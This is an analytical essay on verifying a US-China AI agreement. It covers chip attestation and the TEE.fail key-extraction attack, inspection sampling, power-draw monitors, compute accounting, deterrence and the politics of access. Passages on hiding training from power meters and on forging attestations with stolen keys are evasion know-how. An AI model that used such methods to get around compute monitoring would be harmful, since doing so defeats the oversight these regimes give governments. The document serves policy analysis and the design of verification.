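A verifier could use attestations to check a declared training run. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the company EQTY Lab, in which keys in the processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software present at the start. The same keys also sign a temporary key, which signs any code or data that arrives later. If the developer gives an auditor the full logs, the signatures are evidence that a particular machine ran this software on this data.

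That helps with subgoal 1.A, checking that the prover did the work as declared. It doesn't show what other chips were doing, or what the same chip did while the feature was switched off. In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's version was still an early release for single servers and did not claim to resist sophisticated physical tampering. They add that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in such environments that an attacker can exploit without touching the hardware.

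In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected environments of current Intel and AMD processors. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys, in some cases including the ones that sign attestations. They then used such keys to undermine Nvidia's Confidential Computing, so that AI work could run without the protection it appeared to have. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope for these features.

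That limit makes sense for a cloud customer. A cloud company has a business to lose, and a dishonest employee would have to work on a guarded machine without being noticed. A state that cheats on a treaty may own the machine and employ the guards. It can ruin hundreds of chips while learning how to open one, and a single extracted key may be enough to sign false reports about work done elsewhere. A feature can therefore be close to level 9 for cloud customers but only at level 3 or 4 for verification between rival states.

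Confidential computing may still be useful where the adversary is weaker. Petrie and Aarne think it could be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. For verification between states, they would use it as a stopgap and add seals, independent sensors and intelligence work.

Software alone can't yet replace the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation has certain properties without revealing anything else about it. In principle, it could confirm some claims about AI work without a trusted chip. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, describes such methods as "egregiously expensive" for AI.

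### Trusting whoever made the device

Even if the prover can't break a verification device, its manufacturer could have tampered with it before delivery. Each side may therefore suspect any such device, just as it may suspect the other's network switches. An attestation doesn't rule out tampering, because it relies on a key that the manufacturer may have installed or recorded.

One response is to keep the trusted part small. Harack and colleagues outline a scheme that relies on narrow-purpose verification hardware and a data center that both sides have verified. A simple device with a published design is easier to examine than a leading AI chip, whose design is a trade secret. The parties could also use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. They can publish the configuration and vary its layout, which makes many hidden alterations impractical.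 Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and accept the answer that at least two of them give. But Petrie and Aarne warn that adding suppliers may also increase the risk of one compromised processor sabotaging the chips.

The parties could also select finished devices at random, take them apart and compare them with the published design. If a fraction *f* of the devices has been altered and inspectors examine *n* devices, the chance of finding at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Examining 300 devices gives a 95 per cent chance of detection if 1 in 100 is altered, but only 26 per cent if 1 in 1,000 is. Raising that 26 per cent to 95 per cent would require examining about 3,000 devices.

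The acceptable fraction depends on the total number of devices. One per cent of a million devices is 10,000, and the AI chips they monitor could be enough for a prohibited training run. The formula also depends on inspectors recognising an altered device when they see one. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an unsolved research problem, so an assessor should lower the result. Sampling also has to continue as long as production does, since a factory could change its product after passing the first inspection.

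### How long it takes to cover enough chips

A finished mechanism gives little assurance if most chips don't have it. Suppose every new chip includes the mechanism from a certain date, nobody retires an old chip, and installed compute grows *k*-fold each year. After *t* years, installed compute is kᵗ times its original size, so the old chips make up 1/kᵗ of it.

Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that computing power from Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months. That gives a *k* of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3. The estimate dates from early 2025 and covers only one company's chips, so the table includes faster and slower growth.

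| Growth in installed compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold a year (doubling every 2 years) | 71% | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| 2.3-fold a year (doubling every 10 months) | 44% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| 3.3-fold a year (doubling every 7 months) | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% |

If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, 16 per cent of it would lack the mechanism after two years. That share shrinks as new chips are added, but the number of unmonitored chips stays the same. A country that had the equivalent of a million H100s when the mechanism was introduced would have 6.25 million two years later, and the original million would still be unmonitored. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, those million could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. An assessor should therefore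 convert the percentage into a number of chips and check whether that many could carry out the violation on the specification sheet.

The formula counts time from when all new chips have the mechanism, which may be years after work begins. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add it to every leading chip design. They then use Epoch's data to estimate that old chips would stop being useful for frontier development after a further 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if work began in October 2026, old chips would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034. This measure suits an agreement concerned only with the most advanced systems of the day. It underestimates how long old chips matter under a fixed FLOP limit, because an old chip can contribute to breaking such a limit for as long as it works.

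Adding devices to chips already in use, or retrofitting, could be faster. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a FlexHEG device that sits beside the chip would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The device's processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so factories could mass-produce it sooner. A firmware update would be faster still, but it would usually need the chip designer's signature and would inherit any weakness in the existing chip.

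A retrofitted device is also easier to separate from the chip it monitors, and installers first have to find the chip. New chips pass through a few factories, while old ones are spread across data centers whose owners may not declare them. If retrofitting reaches a fraction *r* of the old chips, the uncovered share is (1 − *r*)/kᵗ. In the example above, reaching 90 per cent would reduce that share from 16 per cent to 1.6 per cent, but this would still leave 100,000 chips uncovered, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

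The agreement could also slow the replacement of old chips. A treaty that limited chip production would reduce *k*, and if installed compute stopped growing, the old chips' share would fall only as their owners retired them. A strict limit on new chips therefore makes it more important to retrofit the old ones or put them in storage where inspectors can count them.

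## How much would it reveal?

Four quantities describe a mechanism's effectiveness. Detection probability is the chance that the mechanism raises an alarm when the prover commits a given violation. The false-alarm rate is the chance that it raises one when the prover has complied. The detection floor is the smallest violation, in FLOP or chip-hours, that the mechanism can distinguish from measurement error. Time to detection runs from the start of the violation until the verifier has evidence it can act on.

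All four quantities depend on the violation, the adversary and the deadline, so the assessor should take these from the specification sheet and estimate the quantities for that case. The same mechanism may detect almost every training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but almost none of 10²⁴ FLOP. A false-alarm rate can apply to one check, one day or one year, and it means little unless the period is stated.

### Setting targets as nuclear inspectors do

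Nuclear inspectors also had to decide how much missing material matters and how soon they needed to know it was missing. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The deadline comes from the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts if it had already built and tested everything else. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have to check plutonium metal much more often than low-enriched uranium.

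The goal for each facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. The quantity component requires inspectors to be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over a whole accounting period, even in many small amounts. The timeliness component requires them to check often enough to rule out the sudden removal of a significant quantity. Planners can then set a target, such as a probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a certain time.

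For AI, the equivalent of a significant quantity would be the amount of computation at which a verifier could no longer rule out a prohibited model. The equivalent of conversion time would be the time the available chips need to perform that much computation. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, the rate of an H100 at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Chips available for the violation | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
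|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

An inspection every three months could interrupt a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips, but would probably come too late for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the same chips. The verifier also needs time to investigate and respond, so it has to detect a run earlier than the times in the table. A prover that starts from a model lawfully trained to just below the limit needs even less time, much as a state with plutonium metal needs less time to build a weapon than one with used fuel.

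The analogy to nuclear safeguards is weaker when it comes to quantities, because the IAEA's figures are based on knowledge of how to build a bomb, while nobody knows exactly how much computation makes a model dangerous. Proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, so an assessor should repeat the calculations for at least two of them.

### How many records to check

Many mechanisms check a random sample of what the prover has declared. Let *f* be the share of records that are false, *s* the chance that a check exposes a false record, and *n* the number of checks. One check succeeds only if it lands on a false record and then exposes it, which has probability *fs*. It finds nothing with probability 1 − *fs*. If the checks are independent, all of them find nothing with probability (1 − *fs*)ⁿ, so the detection probability is

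1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

This is the formula used earlier for sampling finished devices, with *s* added because a check may not expose a false record. As before, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of detection if 1 per cent of records are false and every check on a false record exposes it. If only half of those checks expose it, the chance drops to 78 per cent, and getting back to 95 per cent takes about 600 checks.

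Extra checks help only if each one has an independent chance of success. A value of 0.5 for *s* might instead mean that the assessor thinks the prover's forgeries are equally likely to always fail the check or always pass it. In that case, 300 checks have only a 48 per cent chance of detecting the violation, and more checks cannot raise that chance above 50 per cent. The assessor needs to know why a check would miss a violation before using the formula.

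*f* should come from the violation on the specification sheet. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A disguised run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up 3.2 per cent of that, and 92 perfect checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up 0.32 per cent, and about 930 checks would be needed for the same chance.

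These figures assume that every record covers the same number of chip-hours. A prover that can choose the length of its records could put the whole run into one long record among thousands of short ones. The verifier should therefore draw chip-hours at random and check the records that cover them. It should draw them only after the prover has handed over something that fixes the records' contents, or the prover could correct the chosen records first.

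### From sampling chips to sampling records

Sampling chips to catch training runs goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In that design, firmware on each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory at random moments. An inspector later picks chips at random, checks them for tampering and reads the fingerprints. The prover must then account for the fingerprints with a training transcript, which contains the data, settings and intermediate weights.

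The calculation has the same structure as the one above, but it replaces *f* with the share of the prover's chips that the training run needs, which is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. It replaces *s* with the chance that the chip saved at least one fingerprint during the monitoring period. If a chip saves one fingerprint every ten days on average and the monitoring period is 30 days, that chance is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent.

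Shavit calculates that inspectors of a prover with 100,000 chips would need to examine about 3,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount used to train Google's PaLM model. They would need to examine 771 for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP and 60 for one of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculates that detecting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among them would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

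The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because a fingerprint from the permitted first half is not evidence of a violation. Several companies could also evade it by each lending a small share of their chips to one run, so Shavit suggests that an international verifier treat all owners as one. That would require many more inspections, and he thinks it is probably practical only for the largest runs.

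Later proposals put less trust in the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a verifier that re-runs part of the declared work in a data center both sides trust. Baker and colleagues add network taps and physical sensors, which could be fitted to chips that lack secure firmware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that fingerprints all traffic entering and leaving a data center. A trusted cluster then receives the fingerprints and the original data, which the verifier never sees directly. These designs sample records of work, so their detection rates depend on whether the records cover the violation. The traffic device, for example, addresses the export of a covert job's results but doesn't directly prevent the job. If the results never leave the data center, none of the records are false and sampling finds nothing.

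### What false alarms cost

Checks can also flag honest records by mistake. Suppose each check wrongly flags an honest record 0.1 per cent of the time. Over 300 checks, a compliant prover would have a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of facing at least one false alarm. If the verifier made 300 checks every quarter, the chance over a year would be 70 per cent.

How much an alarm reveals depends on how likely cheating was beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of rounds involve a violation and that, as in the earlier example, a round of 300 checks detects a violation 95 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 rounds, 50 would involve a violation, and the verifier would get an alarm in about 48 of those. It would also get a false alarm in about 246 of the 950 honest rounds, so only 48 of the 294 alarms, or 16 per cent, would be real.

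A verifier who initially put the probability of cheating at 50 per cent would raise it to 79 per cent after an alarm. Two governments could therefore see the same alarm, both reason correctly, and disagree about how likely cheating is. A round without an alarm is more informative in this example, because it lowers a 5 per cent estimate to about 0.35 per cent.

The verifier can make accusations more reliable by requiring two alarms, or by following up each alarm with a different kind of check. The last row of the table shows the result if the follow-up confirms 90 per cent of real violations and 1 per cent of false alarms, which are again illustrative figures.

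| When the verifier accuses | Violations it detects | Compliant provers it accuses | Chance that an accused prover cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one alarm | 95% | 26% | 16% |
| After two alarms in the same round | 80% | 3.7% | 53% |
| After one alarm and a follow-up check | 86% | 0.26% | 95% |

Follow-up seems worthwhile here because it removes 99 per cent of the false accusations and lowers the detection rate by only nine percentage points. The 99 per cent figure is plausible only if the follow-up uses different evidence from the first test. If a faulty log caused the first alarm, another test of the same log will probably fail too. If the follow-up wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, the chance that an accused prover had cheated would be only 26 per cent.

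### Rates from experiments

Researchers have begun to measure these rates. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current. He fitted a model to recordings of permitted work (inference and idling) so that anything different would set off an alarm. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

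At that false-alarm rate, 100,000 separate monitors would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine readings before sending anyone to investigate. The rate for a busy chip is very uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. The monitor watched permitted inference for less than half an hour and raised no alarm, but Kimpson calculates that a test this short is compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour.

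An alarm from this monitor shows only that the work differs from the declaration. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have a legitimate cause.

He also found two ways the monitor could fail. When the reference recordings contained only one kind of inference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of permitted idle time, which any verifier would notice. When training had contaminated the reference, the monitor could miss hidden training while raising no alarms on permitted work. A monitor that raises no alarms may therefore be failing, so the verifier has to test it with known training. Kimpson warns that an easily recognised example is not enough, because a monitor that catches it can still miss training that looks more like permitted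 work. He did not test a prover that adapts its concealment to the monitor.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a power meter for a whole facility, using simulated data. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the power draw pulse. When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector found it in at least 96 per cent of five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window. A day contains 288 windows, so if false alarms were independent, a verifier that acted on every alarm would accuse a compliant operator on 94 per cent of days.

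Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows and set a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for a whole run. The most effective concealment they tried hid 73 per cent of windows, but the combined test still caught 44 per cent of such runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. If the twelve windows in an hour were independent, each with a 27 per cent chance of detection, they would produce at least one detection 98 per cent of the time. The combined test caught fewer runs in that time partly because its false-alarm rate is stricter, and partly because windows from the same run resemble each other and some runs gave almost no signal in any window. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the test would not have raised an alarm however long the verifier watched.

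### Compute accounting and the detection floor

Compute accounting addresses how much work the chips could have done without the verifier's knowledge. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the operator records what its chips did, the verifier confirms the records, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A violation small enough to fit within the chip-hours the verifier cannot account for could go undetected.

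Assume, for illustration, that a verifier can account for the work of 100,000 chips to within 5 per cent. The prover could then be using the equivalent of 5,000 chips for something else:

1. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second each, 5,000 chips perform 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second.
2. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds.
3. The hidden work could therefore reach about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 16 times the strictest limit among published proposals, but below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the revoked US executive order. The hidden chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in six days and 10²⁵ in 58 days, but would need 19 months to reach 10²⁶. A total of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 50 times the computation Shavit lists for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 1.5 times what Wasil and colleagues estimate the most powerful systems of 2024 needed.

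The assessor can also work backwards from a rule to the accuracy it requires. To keep hidden work below 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, the verifier of this cluster would need to reduce the uncertainty to 3.2 per cent. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require 0.32 per cent. For a cluster ten times as large, the uncertainty would have to be one-tenth of these figures, because the limit stays the same while the total grows. The floor will also shift as chips and training methods improve.

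Over longer periods, the uncertainty depends on whether the errors cancel out. If the 5 per cent error is random and independent each quarter, the uncertainty over four quarters is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the verifier's estimate is always off in the same direction, the hidden work could add up to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A prover who discovers a constant error can exploit it slowly, much like diverting plutonium in small amounts.

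Five per cent would be optimistic for a power meter on its own. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfectly accurate meter could not rule out, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The meter shows how much energy the chips used, but the energy per operation depends on factors such as the number format and the voltage, which the prover controls. If the declared work needs less energy than the verifier has to allow for, the prover can use the difference for hidden work.

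Kimpson and colleagues express the work that could be hidden as a share of the most work the machine could do in its declared number format. In the worst case, the share was 1.16; it can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. That figure combines the least favourable values of several quantities, which a real machine might not reach all at once. However, they also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41. The share fell to 0.059 when the prover faced the most restrictions and the verifier had the most information and could re-run declared work.

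For 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 0.059 corresponds to about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and 0.41 to 3.2 × 10²⁶. These conversions are rough because the measurements come from an older chip and count every operation, useful or not. Even so, the best measured case would allow about three times as much hidden work as the 5 per cent example. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place. Power readings cannot confirm that, so compute accounting depends on a separate check of subgoal 1.A.

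### A cheat picks the weakest subgoal

An assessor has to combine the detection rates of single mechanisms into a rate for the regime. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime would detect cheating on subgoal 1.A with 95 per cent probability, on 1.B and 2.A with 90 per cent each, and on 2.B, the search for undeclared clusters, with 40 per cent. The average is 79 per cent, but a prover that knows the rates will build a secret cluster and face a 40 per cent chance of detection.

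Improving the check on subgoal 1.A from 95 to 99 per cent would add nothing against this prover, but raising the rate for 2.B to 70 per cent would raise the whole regime's detection rate to 70 per cent. An assessor should therefore judge a new mechanism by how much it raises the detection rate for the prover's best remaining option. A mechanism with a high detection rate can score close to zero if it covers a subgoal that already had a strong check.

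The detection rate for each subgoal should cover every step the prover would have to take. The IAEA analyses "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, and inspectors may catch any of the steps. A secret data center needs chips, which the prover must buy, smuggle or remove from a declared site. If the verifier has a 40 per cent chance of finding the building and an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing the missing chips, the prover escapes both with probability 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, so the detection rate for that route is 58 per cent.

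### When layers fail together

Layers of verification are attractive because their miss rates multiply when their failures are independent. Two such layers that each miss 30 per cent of violations together miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. But if every violation that defeats one layer also defeats the other, the two still miss 30 per cent.

Most real cases will lie in between. Suppose 10 per cent of violations defeat both layers for a shared reason, and the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer misses 30 per cent of violations overall, it misses about 22 per cent of the rest, and the two layers together miss about 14 per cent of all violations. Adding more layers of the same kind barely helps once most misses come from the shared cause. Six fully independent layers would miss about 0.07 per cent of violations, but six with this shared weakness would miss just over 10 per cent.

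Baker and colleagues propose six layers that they call "largely independent": security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone. Their descriptions suggest, however, that some layers could fail for the same reason. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those same people can lie undetected, so a small, loyal team could defeat both. Taps and sensors both need analysis equipment that neither side has tampered with, so one compromised analysis cluster might disable both.

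An assessor can test for independence by listing what each layer relies on, including suppliers, keys, software, buildings and people. If an item appears under two layers, its failure could defeat both, so that failure needs its own probability. Adding layers also increases false alarms. If two independent layers each flag a compliant prover 1 per cent of the time and either can trigger an accusation, the combined rate is about 2 per cent.

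### When imperfect detection deters

A regime can deter a violation that it would probably have missed. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection under its safeguards to deter states, although it says this effect is essentially impossible to quantify. In a simple model, deterrence depends on the chance of detection (*p*), what a state gains from cheating undetected (*G*) and what it loses if caught (*L*). Cheating has a positive expected value if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. If the chance of detection is 40 per cent, cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the loss is more than 1.5 times the gain.

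False alarms weaken this effect because they punish states that comply. If a compliant state suffers the same loss with probability *q*, complying is better only when (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. With 40 per cent detection and the 26 per cent false-alarm rate from the earlier example, the loss would have to be more than 4.3 times the gain. Follow-up checks that reduce false alarms therefore strengthen deterrence as well as protecting compliant states, provided they don't reduce detection too much.

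Mechanisms can also deter cheating by increasing the resources needed to conceal it. In a small training experiment by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective method of concealing training from the power meter required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. If a similar increase applies to large models, which nobody has tested, a cheating state would need nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as much time, and either would leave more evidence for other mechanisms to detect.

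The model assumes that the state cares about being caught and that detection comes early enough to deny it any gain from cheating. Shavit makes a similar assumption when he describes a prover who breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. A state that is ready to leave the agreement openly may accept that it will be caught if it can finish its AI model before others respond. Against such a state, a mechanism's effectiveness depends on how quickly it detects the violation.

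Deterrence also depends on the prover's own estimate of *p*, which may differ from the true detection rate. A secret intelligence source can raise the chance of catching a cheat without deterring anyone. Unannounced inspections may deter more violations than they find.

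## Would states accept it?

Even a mechanism that would catch almost every violation achieves nothing if a government refuses to install it. An assessor should state the conditions under which governments would accept a mechanism, rather than give it a single score for political feasibility, because the same state may accept it on some terms and refuse it on others. For example, an assessor might write, "Both governments would probably accept records of large training runs if each feared losing control of an AI system more than it feared falling behind, and if inspectors saw only whether a run had passed the limit." Events can prove such a statement wrong, and negotiators can see from it which terms to work on.

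### Who has to agree

Acceptance by China or the United States would depend on many organisations, several of which could block a mechanism or delay it for years. The assessor uses the access and device lines of the specification sheet to list every organisation that would have to sign something, pass a law, hand over data or install equipment. For each one, the assessor asks what it would gain, expose and pay, and what would change its position.

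The table applies these questions to an agreement that Mark Daley describes in a 2026 article for War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. Under the agreement, the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and prohibit undeclared runs of that size. AI labs, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access if the evidence suggested a breach. The table's entries are illustrative judgements.

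| Actor | What it gains | What it exposes or pays | What might change its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Warning of a rival's large training runs | The chance to surprise the rival | A serious AI accident, or a belief that an early lead would be permanent |
| Security services | A lawful view of the rival's computing | Clusters that do secret work | Special handling for those clusters |
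| Legislatures | Evidence that the other side is complying | Money and new legal powers over firms | An election, or a public accusation of cheating |
| Chip makers | Sales that governments might otherwise forbid | Design secrets and customers' trust | The same rule for every manufacturer |
| AI firms | Assurance that competitors face the same limits | Training methods and the timing of new models | Proof that the records stay confidential |
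| Host states, where foreign firms keep chips | Continued access to chips | Control over buildings on their own soil | A seat on the secretariat |

Concessions to one actor can weaken the mechanism. Exempting secret clusters might persuade the security services to accept it, but would also give a cheater somewhere to train AI models. After each concession, the assessor should update the specification sheet and estimate effectiveness again.

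Host states may have little choice about accepting inspections. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a US rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. A country that depends on such licences might accept inspections in return for chips, but perhaps only until it found another supplier.

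A leader's approval may also not reach the people who would run the mechanism. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in the US and Chinese governments. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing advanced models, but it cannot license a model or stop its release. The security agencies have more authority but less of this expertise. In China, at least eight bodies have a stake, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the state security ministry and the armed forces, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks.

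The two governments held an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society says this was mainly because the dialogue was staffed by general diplomats and White House officials, who lacked both technical capacity and authority over frontier models. An assessor should therefore name the office on each side that would approve the mechanism and the office that would operate it, and mark the entry as missing if neither exists.

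### The transparency-security tradeoff

According to Daley's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman suggest that arms control is so rare because the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. Harack and colleagues call this tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examine.

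In a simple model, access runs on one scale from none to complete. The verifier needs at least *A* to be confident enough, and the prover will tolerate at most *B* before the harm outweighs what it gains from the agreement. They can agree only if *A* is no greater than *B*. When each state checks the other, this condition must hold whichever state is the verifier.

A better mechanism lowers *A* by getting more evidence from the same access, or raises *B* by making that access less revealing. Greater fear of AI also raises *B*, while greater distrust of the rival raises *A*. Offering more access doesn't help if *A* is above *B*, because the prover will refuse any offer that would satisfy the verifier.

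The physical form of a technology affects how far apart the two numbers are. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare fixed missiles with biological weapons. A missile silo is large, immobile and has few other uses, so a rival can learn a lot about it from outside. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets. Daley notes that this is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification regime, along with disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

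Data centers fall between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking that a training run stayed below a limit could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. The tradeoff is therefore fairly mild when the verifier only looks for clusters, but much harsher when it checks what they are doing.

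### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so the parties discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

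Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Inspections that reassured one side also gave it opportunities to spy on the other.

A hypothetical example shows what science could and couldn't contribute. Suppose the instruments recorded 20 suspicious tremors in a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Three inspections would have had a 15 per cent chance of finding it, and seven a 35 per cent chance. If four of the tremors were tests, three inspections would have had a 51 per cent chance of finding at least one, and seven an 85 per cent chance.

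Whether any of those figures is good enough depends on what the cheat stands to lose. In the simple deterrence model from the previous section, three inspections make one secret test not worthwhile if the loss from exposure is more than 5.7 times the gain. With seven inspections, the loss has to be more than 1.9 times the gain. An official who thought exposure would be a disaster for Moscow could therefore accept three inspections, while one who thought it would matter little to Moscow could reasonably reject seven.

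An assessor of an AI verification mechanism should give each government the detection rate at each of several levels of access, without declaring any level sufficient. If two governments disagree about which level is acceptable, more precise measurements may not resolve the disagreement.

### Ways to ease the tradeoff

The 1963 negotiators eventually narrowed the agreement by leaving out underground tests, the category that required intrusive inspections. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor largely from outside. An AI agreement could similarly cover only very large training runs in civilian data centers. But underground testing continued after 1963, and an AI developer could move prohibited work into whatever category the agreement left out.

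Confidential checking keeps the wider scope but limits what the verifier learns. The prover's data goes into a device or data center that both sides trust, and only an answer comes out, such as whether a run exceeded the limit. Daley calls the property such a system needs "filterability". The system itself has to separate the answer from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore secrets, and the prover must be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and passed on.

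In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But, as IFP found, such proofs still require extremely large amounts of computation for large AI workloads, so most proposals also depend on hardware that each side may suspect the other of tampering with. Daley calls it conjecture that anyone could make filterability work for frontier compute against a state.

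A neutral facility might ease that suspicion by putting the checking equipment somewhere neither side controls, but a neutral host is hard to find. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that a country with frontier labs makes a poor verifier because it could go easy on its own labs or use inspections to learn from their competitors. The article recommends Australia, which has no frontier labs, as a contributor to an international verification body, though it concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see a US ally as neutral. Countries allied with neither power might be more acceptable, but a host has to keep both powers' intelligence services out of the building, and either power may refuse to send model weights abroad at all.

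Reciprocity gives each side a reason to keep its demands reasonable, since it must grant the other side whatever access it requests. It works best when the two sides have similar things to hide. Identical inspections would probably reveal more useful training methods in the country with the better AI, so they could benefit the country that is behind more. A rule that applies equally to both countries can also favor one of them. If US companies design the chips used in both countries and Washington can give those companies orders, a rule about features inside the chip gives Washington more influence than it gives Beijing.

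### Could better verification make agreement harder?

Daley's main argument is that solving one verification problem in AI can worsen another. A verifier who wants more confidence asks for more evidence, which exposes more secrets. Filtering the evidence protects the secrets but leaves the verifier less certain. Better AI analysis can reduce that uncertainty, but the same software can extract more secrets from the evidence. Domestic opponents can then use any remaining doubt to demand more access, which would expose more secrets.

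A series of summary reports on chip use could reveal how often a lab runs experiments. Records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's data centers are. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, power readings and job advertisements, or store them until it had better software to analyze them. The prover therefore has to consider what the reports might reveal years later.

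Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, although they make four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve quickly, armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work. They still conclude that states could verify rules about data center computations after a few years of serious effort. Their scheme would put simple verification devices in data centers and use a separate data center, which both sides had verified, to run checks without exposing the data.

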